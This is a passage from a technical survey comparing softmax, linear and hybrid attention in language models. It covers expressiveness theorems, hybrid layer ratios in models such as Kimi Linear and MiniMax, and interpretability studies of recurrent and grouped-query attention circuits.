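Under some conditions, the difference between the two rules disappears as the text gets longer. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study a single softmax layer whose tokens are independent random draws from one distribution. If that distribution is normal, with mean m and covariance Γ, the output for a query token z approaches

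Vm + VΓKᵀQz

where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. This is a fixed vector plus a fixed matrix times z, so the exponential has vanished.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let each token's content x come from a standard normal distribution, its value also be x, and its score for the query be ax. Weighting a normal distribution by e^(ax) shifts its mean by a, so the softmax average over a very long text is a. Linear attention divided by the text length gives the average of ax², which is also a because x² averages 1.

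The convergence can be slow. With a = 5, softmax needs tokens with contents around 5, and only about one token in 3.5 million exceeds that value. In a text of a few thousand tokens, the output would fall well short of 5. The general bound has the same property. For text length L and spread σ, the expected squared error is at most

c₁ × σ⁶ × log(L) / L^(c₂/σ²)

so the error may shrink very slowly when the contents vary widely. The constants also depend on the attention matrices.

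Boursier and Boyer prove that the agreement persists throughout training on a broad class of tasks. Proofs about how linear attention learns can therefore carry over to softmax, as they do for linear regression from examples in the prompt. This is useful because many theoretical papers analyze linear attention instead of softmax.

But the theorem covers only one layer, and it assumes that tokens are drawn independently from one distribution. This assumption excludes the cases where softmax does best, such as single-location regression or recalling a secret code from a long document. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect linear layers to replace softmax layers in language models.

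### Linear layers cannot replace missing full-attention layers

The most direct result about hybrids concerns questions that take several lookups. Suppose a text lists the mayor of every city, then the city where each person lives, and then names one person. Finding that person's mayor takes two lookups, first the city and then the mayor. A linear layer processes the list of mayors before the name, so the name can't determine which mayor the layer keeps.

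Ye and colleagues study a harder version called L-sequential function composition. The model has to make L lookups in a row, each in a table that appears earlier in the text than the previous one. Every lookup after the first also depends on a query at the end of the text. A transformer with L + 1 full-attention layers can solve the task, and its size needs to grow only very slowly with the length of the text. Ye and colleagues prove that a small hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers can't solve it, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them. For two lookups, a small hybrid with one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails, while a transformer with three full-attention layers and no linear ones can succeed.

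The proof models each layer as communication between players who each hold one of the tables. A linear layer can send only a message the size of its memory, and only in one direction, so even thousands of linear layers transmit too little information. The argument depends on the size of the memory and not on the update rule, so it also covers DeltaNet and Mamba, and better gates can't remove the limit.

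*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (ICML 2026) compares L − 1 full-attention layers with L + 1 in its theorem, a gap of two, but claims in its lay summary that linear layers can't make up for just one missing full-attention layer. Earlier work had already shown that L full-attention layers fail unless they are very large.

The size condition is a more serious limitation for practical use. The proof requires

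H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L+2))

where H is the number of heads, d their size, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the text. For 16 heads with 128 coordinates at 16 bits, the left side is 32,768. With two lookups, the exponent on the right is 1/1,024, so the text would need more than 10^4,600 tokens. The theorem establishes that the two kinds of layer differ in principle, but it makes no prediction about any model that exists.

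It also applies only to a single pass through the model. Ye and colleagues note that even a small one-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes out intermediate steps. Written reasoning may help recurrent models less, because each step still depends on the compressed memory. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, one-layer recurrent networks that write out their reasoning remain much weaker than transformers that do the same.

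### How many full-attention layers does a hybrid need?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied this question by training 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. They tested six kinds of linear attention, alone and in hybrids with 3 to 24 linear layers per full-attention layer. They trained all models of the same size on the same amount of data.

The ratio of linear to full attention layers hardly affected ordinary language benchmarks. In the larger models, most averages were between 0.55 and 0.57 at every ratio. Recall depended on the ratio much more. On RULER, most purely linear models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for the full transformer, while most hybrids came close to the transformer or passed it at 3:1. Going from 24:1 to 3:1 nearly doubled recall, so a developer who chose the ratio by average benchmark score could easily pick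 one that gives poor recall.

Adding full-attention layers changed how the linear rules ranked. Gated DeltaNet did best among the purely linear models at both sizes. In the hybrids, HGRN-2, a gated design without the delta rule, beat it at the smaller size and matched it at the larger one. RetNet, which uses the same fixed-decay mechanism as Lightning Attention, had almost no recall even with a few full-attention layers.

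Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend HGRN-2 or Gated DeltaNet with a ratio of linear to full-attention layers between 3:1 and 6:1, which cuts the stored keys and values to between a quarter and a seventh. Their explanations of why some rules combine better than others are less certain, because they compared whole designs instead of varying one component at a time. They also used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, far shorter than those for which developers want linear attention.

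### Kimi Linear against full attention

Until late 2025, the usual argument for hybrids was that they saved a lot of memory and lost little accuracy. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) went further and claimed that their hybrid was better than full attention under the same training recipe. The model has 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. It repeats three KDA layers followed by one layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. The comparison model uses MLA in every layer. Both models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

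| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, before fine-tuning | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH, before fine-tuning | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus (programming), after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear does better than the full-attention model on most of the evaluated tasks and has better averages, but it ties or loses on several, so the full results don't quite support the abstract's claim that it is better on all of them. It also improved faster during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

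Only one layer in four stores keys and values for every token, which cuts the memory needed for them by up to 75 percent. At a million tokens, the model generates up to six times as many tokens per second. It reads a prompt of that length 2.9 times as fast, but there is little difference at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Kimi Linear's better scores on long texts come partly from its softmax layers, which have no position information, so the KDA layers have to track the order of tokens. With RoPE in the softmax layers, the average fell to 51.8, slightly below full attention. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA scored 51.2.

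A smaller experiment in *Kimi Linear* supports the 3:1 ratio. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.65 at 3:1, 5.66 at 1:1, 5.70 at 7:1 and 5.82 at 15:1, compared with 5.77 for full attention alone. A model that mixes the two kinds of layer can therefore predict text better than one with only full attention, at least at this scale. The difference between 3:1 and 1:1 is too small to matter, so the choice between them depends on efficiency.

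### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax had adopted hybrids earlier and at a larger scale. According to Li Na's Chinese-language history of these designs, *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (2026), the company first hoped to avoid softmax entirely. A purely linear model with about 15 billion parameters nearly matched a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving details from long texts. After about 3,700 trial runs, MiniMax settled on seven Lightning Attention layers for every softmax layer. The resulting model, MiniMax-Text-01, had 456 billion parameters and came out in January 2025.

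Its successor M2 has full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explains the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and LongBench, but at a larger scale it had clear deficits in complex multi-step reasoning. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But they did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they had not thought to test for.

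Linear attention also had practical problems. It was much more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and MiniMax had already run into serious precision problems while training an earlier model with reinforcement learning. The software for reusing a stored conversation, or for drafting several tokens at once and checking them together, was also less mature. Sun expected these problems to be solvable.

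*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats the conclusion that no efficient variant reliably matched full attention, but its detailed results are for a different kind of hybrid, in which the layers that replace full attention use softmax over a sliding window of recent tokens. This hybrid scored almost the same as full attention on MMLU (85.6 versus 85.5), and both scored 99.0 on two RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 72.0 instead of 90.0 on one of these tasks and 93.0 instead of 99.0 on the other. These results confirm that standard tests can miss large losses on long texts, but they don't measure linear attention, and Sun gives no scores for the reasoning deficit in the linear hybrid.

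The sliding-window experiment was also at a disadvantage because MiniMax converted a model it had already partly trained with full attention. According to Sun, the heads that retrieve information from far back in the text had formed early and hardly adapted afterward. The team could have kept full attention in those heads, but considered it nearly impossible to find them all. Sun adds that attention sinks were not the cause. Earlier methods for converting trained softmax models into linear-attention hybrids had similar trouble. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* notes that they needed more than 10 billion tokens of further training and still did poorly on long texts.

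MiniMax's and Moonshot's results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the two companies tested different designs. MiniMax used a fixed decay and a 7:1 ratio of linear to softmax layers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of decay was the worst for recall, and the range of ratios they recommend stops at 6:1. Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses the delta rule, an adjustable decay and more than twice as many softmax layers per linear layer. MiniMax's result is therefore weak evidence against designs like KDA.

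However, the deficit that worried MiniMax appeared only at a larger scale, on tasks that the usual benchmarks did not cover. Moonshot's matched comparison used a model with about a tenth as many parameters as MiniMax-Text-01, so it can't rule out the same problem. The theorem about repeated lookups doesn't apply at realistic lengths, so it can't be assumed to explain MiniMax's deficit, although both involve several steps and too few full-attention layers. Nobody seems to have traced the deficit to a mechanism inside the model.

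### Which models use hybrids in 2026

Several large open models now use linear attention in most of their layers. The layer counts in the table come from Raschka's *Hybrid attention* and from Li Na, and the model sizes come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Parameters | Linear rule | Linear layers : other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 45 : 15 |
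| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | Mamba-2 | 40 : 8 |
| Ling 2.5 | 1 trillion | Lightning Attention | 7 : 1 (ratio) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | KDA | 34 : 11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 : 1 (ratio) |

Kimi K3 is also close to 3:1. Most of these ratios are within the range that Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommended based on much smaller models. The exception is Ling 2.5, which uses the same rule and ratio that MiniMax gave up.

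Adoption is not good evidence of quality, because these models also differ in their data, size and software. Ling's developers report that it runs 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, on texts of 32,000 tokens. Raschka points out that this figure compares two complete systems, so the speedup can't be credited to Lightning Attention. Matched experiments like the one on Kimi Linear are still rare at this scale.

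MiniMax later replaced full attention with sparse attention in its M3 model, released in June 2026. Sparse attention keeps all earlier tokens but applies softmax only to a selection of them. Li Na attributes the change to AI agents, whose record of searches, code and error messages grows with every step, so full attention needs more and more computation. According to MiniMax, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token at a context length of a million tokens.

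Models have since begun to combine linear and sparse attention. In GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the layers between the linear ones use sparse attention, so no layer in either model applies softmax to the whole text.

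## Reading linear and hybrid models

A softmax layer computes an attention weight for every pair of tokens, so researchers can save and inspect those weights. A linear layer doesn't compute them and instead combines all earlier tokens in a memory matrix of thousands of numbers, where they overlap. But the layer builds this matrix by a known rule, so researchers can calculate afterwards how much each token contributed to an output.

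### The attention map that a linear layer implies

In plain linear attention, the implied weight of token j at position i is its attention score, qᵢ · kⱼ, which can be negative.

For Gated DeltaNet, the weight takes more work to derive. Its update, which combines decay with the delta rule, is

new S = α × old S × (I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Here α is the decay factor, β the write strength and I the identity matrix. Let M stand for α(I − βkkᵀ), the part that decays and erases. Token j adds βⱼvⱼkⱼᵀ to the memory, and every later token multiplies that contribution by its own M. When the query of token i reads the memory, the value of token j therefore has the weight

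weight of j at i = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Mⱼ₊₁ Mⱼ₊₂ … Mᵢ qᵢ

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, derives the same chain of matrices for a small change to the memory. Every token between j and i contributes a matrix to the chain, so each of them can change the weight of j. For a single token m in between, the change is

weight of j = αₘ × (weight of j without m − c × weight of m)

where c is the weight that j would have had just before m if the query had been m's key. A token thus takes weight from earlier tokens in proportion to its own weight and to how much their keys overlap with its key.

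Suppose the context contains two tokens with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.6). The table shows how their weights change when a third token with the key (0.6, 0.8) comes before the query. β is 1 throughout, and the rows with decay use a decay factor of 0.5 at the third token.

| Rule | Weights of two tokens | Weights of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.27, 0.39 |
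| Plain linear attention | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.96 |
| Decay only | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.96 |
| Delta rule | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.22, −0.17, 0.96 |
| Decay and delta rule | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.11, −0.08, 0.96 |

Under softmax, the third token affects the first two weights only through the normalizer, so it shrinks both by the same factor. Decay also shrinks all earlier weights by a common factor. The delta rule changes the ratio between the first two weights and makes the second one negative. This happens because the third token erased whatever the memory had stored along its own key, which overlapped with the second token's key. The negative weight doesn't mean that the second token is evidence against anything.

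The implied weights depend on keys, queries, decay factors and write strengths, but not on values, so setting one token's value to zero leaves the whole map of weights unchanged. The token still erases older content. Removing its full effect on the memory also requires setting its write strength to zero and its decay factor to one.

### From maps to signed contributions

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) compared the implied attention maps of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with the ordinary attention maps of Pythia-160m, a softmax model trained on the same text. The maps looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) found a similar resemblance in a larger Mamba and in two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin, although RWKV's maps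 had distinct horizontal tiles.

Both papers plotted the absolute values of the recurrent models' weights and rescaled them to a common range. A weight of −0.17 then looks the same as one of 0.17, and a map of tiny weights looks as strong as any other. So the resemblance between the maps is weak evidence that they mean the same thing.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign and traces each token's effect through the whole model. It holds a response fixed and computes its log-probability twice, once with the original prompt and once with selected tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the difference among those tokens. Ordinary gradients don't add up to this difference, because they describe tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one.

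They solve this by multiplying the change in each factor by the other factor's average over the two runs. Suppose masking a token lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 3 to 2. The product falls by 1.4, from 1.8 to 0.4. The change in value accounts for 0.4 of that drop, which is the average weight of 0.4 times 1. The change in weight accounts for the other 1.0, which is the average value of 2.5 times 0.4. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method passes each share back through all the memory updates between a token and the query that reads it.

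Liang and colleagues tested the results by deleting tokens in order of their supposed importance and measuring how quickly the response became less likely. On Qwen3-8B, a softmax model, their method had the best average on 10 of 13 tasks in one version of this test. On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, it beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks in that version and on 12 in another.

Signed attribution therefore works in at least one large hybrid. But the contributions add up to the right total by construction, and splitting joint effects equally is a convention. The deletion tests compare attribution methods within one model, so they don't show whether the hybrid is harder to explain than the softmax model.

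### Do recurrent models recall facts as transformers do?

Researchers can use patching to compare mechanisms more directly, for example in associative recall. In this task, a model that reads "A 2 C 3 F 9" and then the key C must output 3. Transformers usually solve this by induction. One layer attaches information about each key to the value that follows it, and a later layer retrieves the value labeled with the queried key.

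In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on texts with 32 such pairs. They corrupted the relevant key, which made the right answer unlikely, then restored the original vector at a single position just before the second layer. If restoring it at the value token makes the right answer likely again, the first layer has attached the key to the value. If restoring it at the final query does so, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the percent probability of the right answer in the largest models.

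| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which combine each token with the few tokens just before it. It uses the same mechanism as the transformer, so linear attention alone doesn't lead to a different mechanism. Mamba and DeltaNet seem to retrieve the answer in a single layer.

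But each Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, and Mamba failed the task when Arora and colleagues removed it. They then patched the convolution's output inside the layers and found that, in nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved information about the key to the next key in the text. Mamba therefore carried out both steps of induction within one layer, which patching between layers could not reveal. Arora and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for DeltaNet.

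The finding also makes implied attention maps harder to interpret. If the model stores the pair "A 2" at the following C, a correctly computed map will presumably show a large weight on C when the model recalls the 2. Mixing before the attention step caused the same kind of problem in Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks. Gated DeltaNet also normally has short convolutions.

The mechanism can change with the task. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which a grammar links keys and values, which need not be adjacent. Mamba could learn this one without convolutions, reaching 93.4 percent, and when it did, it used two-layer induction like a transformer.

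Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found the same mechanism in transformers and recurrent models. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer combines these summaries to find the right letter. They attribute the conflict with Arora and colleagues' findings to the difference between shallow models trained on artificial tasks and full language models.

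Their clearest numbers come from a transformer. They removed the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B until only those needed for MMLU remained. Disabling one gather head then lowered its MMLU accuracy from 66 to 24 percent, which is about chance. Disabling one aggregate head lowered it to 26 percent. The average on tests of factual knowledge stayed at 39 percent. The effect might be smaller in the full model, where later layers could make up for a missing head.

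In the recurrent models, a few heads out of thousands also did this. But these heads' implied attention patterns were smoother, and the models needed more heads to perform comparably. Their circuits for this behavior are therefore larger, even though the steps are the same. One of the two recurrent models had learned from Llama's outputs and might have inherited its mechanism, but the other, Falcon-Mamba-7B, had not learned from those outputs.

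On this evidence, recurrent models can recall with the same two steps as transformers, but they may carry them out less sharply and in different components. The evidence is stronger for Mamba than for the delta-rule layers in most of the new hybrids.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding meaningful patterns inside transformers. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then check whether each direction corresponds to something recognizable, such as a name or a list marker.

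Young adapted the method to recurrent memory. In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds the product of one key and one value, so Young gave every dictionary entry the same form. An entry for a 128 × 128 memory then needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. The shared form also lets Young run a causal test by removing what a token wrote to memory, inserting the matching dictionary entry and letting the model continue.

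In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid, using the entry kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions. Doing better than deletion is a weak standard, though. The median disturbance with the entry was 37 percent as large as with deletion in layer 9, but still more than 70 percent as large in layers 1 and 17. An ordinary autoencoder, reduced afterwards to a single key–value product, did just as well in layer 9. The test also leaves the token's erasure in place, so it covers only half of the delta rule.

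Results on other models are mixed. The entries beat deletion at 88.1 percent of positions in a small Mamba-2 model, but did about as well as chance in RWKV-7. In Qwen3.5-4B, they beat deletion only 48 percent of the time, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memory with a quarter of the error it had in the smaller model. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the memory well even if its entries don't match what the model writes. After retraining with another random seed, fewer than 1 percent of the autoencoder's entries closely matched the earlier ones.

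Young also derived a formula for how an extra entry in memory changes the score of a possible next word. It multiplies three factors: the decay since the entry was written, the match between the entry's key and the later query, and the match between its value and the word's output vector. The formula leaves out later erasure, so it works best when later keys hardly overlap with the entry. For eight dictionary entries, it explained a median of 98 percent of the variation in measured effects. When Young used it to choose new directions to write, it predicted the sign of the effect in 84.6 percent of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes correlated at only 0.16.

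Steering worked in a narrow range. Young wrote a chosen word's direction into three consecutive memory positions at three times the usual strength. When the model had originally ranked the chosen word between 100th and 1,000th, the word appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Across all four groups of target words (1,200 trials), the rate rose only from 8.3 to 25.0 percent, and all of the gain came from this one group. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

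A separate experiment on Qwen3.5-4B strengthened entries that were active at sentence boundaries, which reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. Strengthening random entries did not reduce line breaks. A similar experiment failed to change how often the model wrote capitalized words, apparently because no entry in that layer clearly separated names from other words.

### Where retrieval ends up in hybrids

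To interpret a hybrid model, a researcher needs to know which kind of layer retrieves information. Bick and colleagues found that the aggregate heads in the hybrid model Zamba-2-7B are in its attention layers. They also found that replacing one gather or aggregate head in a pretrained recurrent model with attention raised MMLU accuracy more than putting attention anywhere else.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* reports a broader comparison of small hybrids that alternate full softmax attention with a layer that needs less compute, either a recurrent layer or softmax attention over a sliding window. After training, the researchers limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions that depend on distant text much worse in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers made little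 difference, even for Gated DeltaNet, whose memory can in principle reach back to the start of the text.

Probes supported the same conclusion. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The models processed 16,000 tokens containing one of eight possible numbers, and a probe predicted the number from the last token's vector after each layer. Chance accuracy is 12.5 percent. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, accuracy was 27.1 percent after one of the linear layers and 74.4 percent after the full-attention layer that followed. In the Mamba-2 hybrid, one full-attention layer raised accuracy from 15.1 to 61.7 percent.

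The researchers also looked for retrieval heads, which put much of their weight on the relevant passage. They searched only in full-attention layers, so the search can't show that linear heads don't retrieve. The argument rests on the other two tests, which used weak linear layers. To keep model sizes equal, the researchers gave each Gated DeltaNet head a 46 × 46 memory, which has about an eighth as many entries as a 128 × 128 one. They also removed the short convolutions that Mamba needed for recall in Arora and colleagues' experiments. When they checked the smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid, they found that removing the convolutions caused no lasting loss on long texts. But linear layers with larger memories might still do some of the retrieval, and the study did not include Kimi Delta Attention.

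The choice of sliding-window or recurrent layers did affect how quickly retrieval heads formed. These heads stayed unfocused for longer with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens than with smaller windows or recurrent layers. The researchers attribute this to the large window already containing most of what the model needs to predict the next word, which leaves the full-attention layers little training signal to look further back. With enough training, the hybrids performed similarly on long texts.

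In a hybrid model, the heads that retrieve distant information are probably in the softmax layers, where they are easier to interpret because their attention weights are directly available. But the linear layers still compute the vectors those heads take as input, so the rest of the circuit may be in these less readable layers.

### Choosing which heads keep full attention

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) used interpretability to design a hybrid. They searched Qwen3-1.7B, a softmax model with 448 heads, for the heads that retrieve distant information. MiniMax had considered it nearly impossible to find all such heads in its own model.

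They patched one head at a time between two texts that differed only in a hidden number. They counted a head as critical if patching it lowered the preference for the correct number by at least 1 percent of the maximum possible. To measure only the head's direct effect, they fixed the outputs of all later attention heads so those heads could not compensate. In a second round of patching, they found earlier heads that supply information to the critical ones.

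Only 29 heads were critical for retrieval, and 407 had an effect below half a percent. Ten layers contained heads of both kinds, so a hybrid that converts whole layers would either lose important heads or keep many unimportant ones. As a check, disabling the few highest-ranked heads during text generation made retrieval collapse, while disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage.

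They then kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the rest to Gated DeltaNet and trained the hybrid to imitate the original. The table compares ways of choosing which heads keep full attention. The first two columns give accuracy in finding one hidden item, at lengths within and beyond the original model's range. The last column averages four harder tests of reasoning and knowledge.

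| Choice of heads | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 64,000–256,000 tokens | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| Random over the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Most important over the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

Choosing the most important heads across the whole model clearly worked best for retrieval. But choosing the most important heads within each layer was no better than choosing at random on the longest texts, so much of the gain there seems to come from giving some layers more full attention than others. Testing randomly chosen heads, with the same number per layer as in the best version, would separate the effect of which heads are chosen from the effect of how many each layer gets. Tan and colleagues also tested retrieval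 on the same five types of task they had used to find the heads, which probably makes the method look better than it would on other long-text tasks.

*HydraHead* applied patching to the original softmax model, so it is good evidence that causal analysis of softmax heads can be useful for design. It doesn't show that anyone can read the linear heads that replaced them.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found no advantage in mixing the two kinds of attention within a layer. That experiment used sliding windows and trained models from scratch, so retrieval heads could form wherever full attention was available. Tan and colleagues started from a model whose retrieval heads were already in fixed positions, so choosing heads individually may matter mainly when converting an existing model.

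### Can one number measure interpretability?

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, August 2026) surveys 21 attention methods and rates each on a common scale from 1 to 10 for efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability. Ordinary softmax attention gets 6 for interpretability. Longformer, which restricts most tokens to a local window, gets 7 because small windows make patterns easier to analyze.

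One person assigned all the scores. To test how stable the ranking is, Singh assumed that each score could be off by one point and simulated 200,000 sets of altered scores. On average, a method moved more than one place in 67 to 70 percent of them. Rankings from randomly drawn scores were equally stable overall, so the survey supports only coarse comparisons between groups of methods.

A more basic problem is that the interpretability score mainly reflects the tools and theory available for a design, as Singh acknowledges. Its criteria include whether probing tools and sparse autoencoders exist. A new tool like Young's autoencoder could therefore raise Gated DeltaNet's score without any change to the model. Interpretability researchers have studied softmax models for years, so a low score for a recurrent model may only mean that few people have tried to interpret it.

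To separate the two, researchers would have to apply equally developed methods to matched models and measure the same things in each, such as how many heads a behavior depends on and how well interventions confirm the explanation. Arora and colleagues came close to this, but they used small models and artificial tasks.

### Olmicro as test material

On November 30, 2026, the research institute Ai2 released models better suited to such experiments. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five open language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, in which 80 percent of the layers use Gated DeltaNet and 20 percent use full attention. Ai2 trained all five with the same three-stage recipe and published the data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The models accept up to 64,000 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the Pythia models that many interpretability researchers still use.

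The checkpoints would let researchers track when retrieval heads form in the full-attention layers and whether the linear layers ever do some of the retrieval. Olmicro has no positional encodings, so its Gated DeltaNet layers probably supply much of the information about word order. Researchers could test this by patching the outputs of those layers between two texts that have the same words in a different order.

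Olmicro can't isolate the effect of the attention rule, because all five models are hybrids. But pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so even a small lab could use the published data and code to train a version with softmax in every layer. It could then compare the circuits for the same behavior in both models.

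## Shared keys and sparse attention: measured effects on circuits

Two models may have different circuits because they differ in whether heads share keys and values, or in how many earlier tokens each head uses, rather than in normalization. Both choices are compatible with softmax. If these choices change circuits a lot, experiments on normalization have to control for them. They are also among the few changes to attention for which researchers have counted the parts of circuits.

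### Grouped-query attention

Grouped-query attention divides the heads into groups that share keys and values, which reduces how many the model has to store while it generates text. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so it stores a seventh of what it would if each head had its own set. Each head still has its own queries and computes its own softmax weights, so two heads in a group can attend to different tokens.

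*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this sharing also makes circuits much more concentrated. The study compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, on three tasks. The first requires the model to track names, continuing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". The second is induction on random tokens. The third uses 493 simple facts, such as the capital of France.

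Venkatesh disabled heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cause 80 percent damage. Venkatesh did this twice for facts, once with all the facts a model knew and once with only the facts that every model in its family knew.

| Model | Keys and values | Names | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | separate | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
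| Pythia-1.4B | separate | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | separate | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | shared | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | shared | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports that circuits involve one or two heads when keys and values are shared, and tens to hundreds when they aren't. The difference is less clear in its table, where Pythia needed at most five ablations on the names task and the two larger Qwen models needed six for induction. The text gives eight ablations for facts in the smallest Qwen model, but the table gives one.

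Three of the four Pythia-160M entries don't measure circuit size. The model did worse than chance on induction, so there was no induction circuit to break. It kept more than a fifth of its accuracy on facts until 135 of its 144 heads were removed, which suggests it hardly needed attention for those facts.

Size doesn't explain the contrast, since Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are about equally large. But all the models with shared keys are Qwen models and all the others are Pythia models. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. In the tests of facts, the Pythia models were also given sentences to complete, while the Qwen models were given prompts in a question-and-answer format.

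There is also a large difference within the Qwen family that sharing can't explain. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have two sets of keys and values per layer, but disabling all attention in the first layer lowers accuracy on facts by 36 percent in the smaller model and 97 percent in the larger one.

### What one ablation removes

How heads are counted may matter even more than which models are chosen. In a Qwen model, one ablation disables a shared set of keys and values, and therefore every head in the group. That is six of the 12 heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with one of 16 in Pythia-1.4B. The five most important heads for the names task in Qwen2.5-1.5B all belong to the same group, as we would expect if disabling any of them disables them all.

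If the induction test worked the same way, six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have disabled up to 36 heads, more than the 22 disabled in Pythia-1.4B. A fairer comparison would disable Pythia's heads in blocks that each cover the same share of a layer as each Qwen ablation does.

Another reason for caution is that the critical heads in the two larger Qwen models are in the first layer, for both names and facts. All later layers depend on what the first one writes to the residual stream, so disabling a quarter or half of its attention might damage the model's processing of text in general. Venkatesh's controls disabled heads in other layers, which did no harm. Checking whether the model could still predict ordinary text after the same ablation would have been more informative.

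Removing a single set of keys and values made the two smaller Qwen models assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. This looks like general damage, because a model that had lost only information about the names should assign them about equal probability.

Even a clean ablation shows only how few heads must be removed to break a behavior. The circuit behind it can be much larger, because a behavior that depends on many heads can fail when one is missing. For example, Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that divided the names circuit in GPT-2 small into 26 heads with seven functions.

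Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits are more stable. The same heads mattered for both sets of facts, whereas the most important head in Pythia-6.9B moved from layer 4 to layer 16. Stability would help with monitoring, since a monitor has to watch the same component on every input. But the two sets overlapped far more for Qwen. The facts the whole family knew made up 70 to 86 percent of each Qwen model's own set, compared with 24 percent for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where the share was 92 percent, the count didn't change either.

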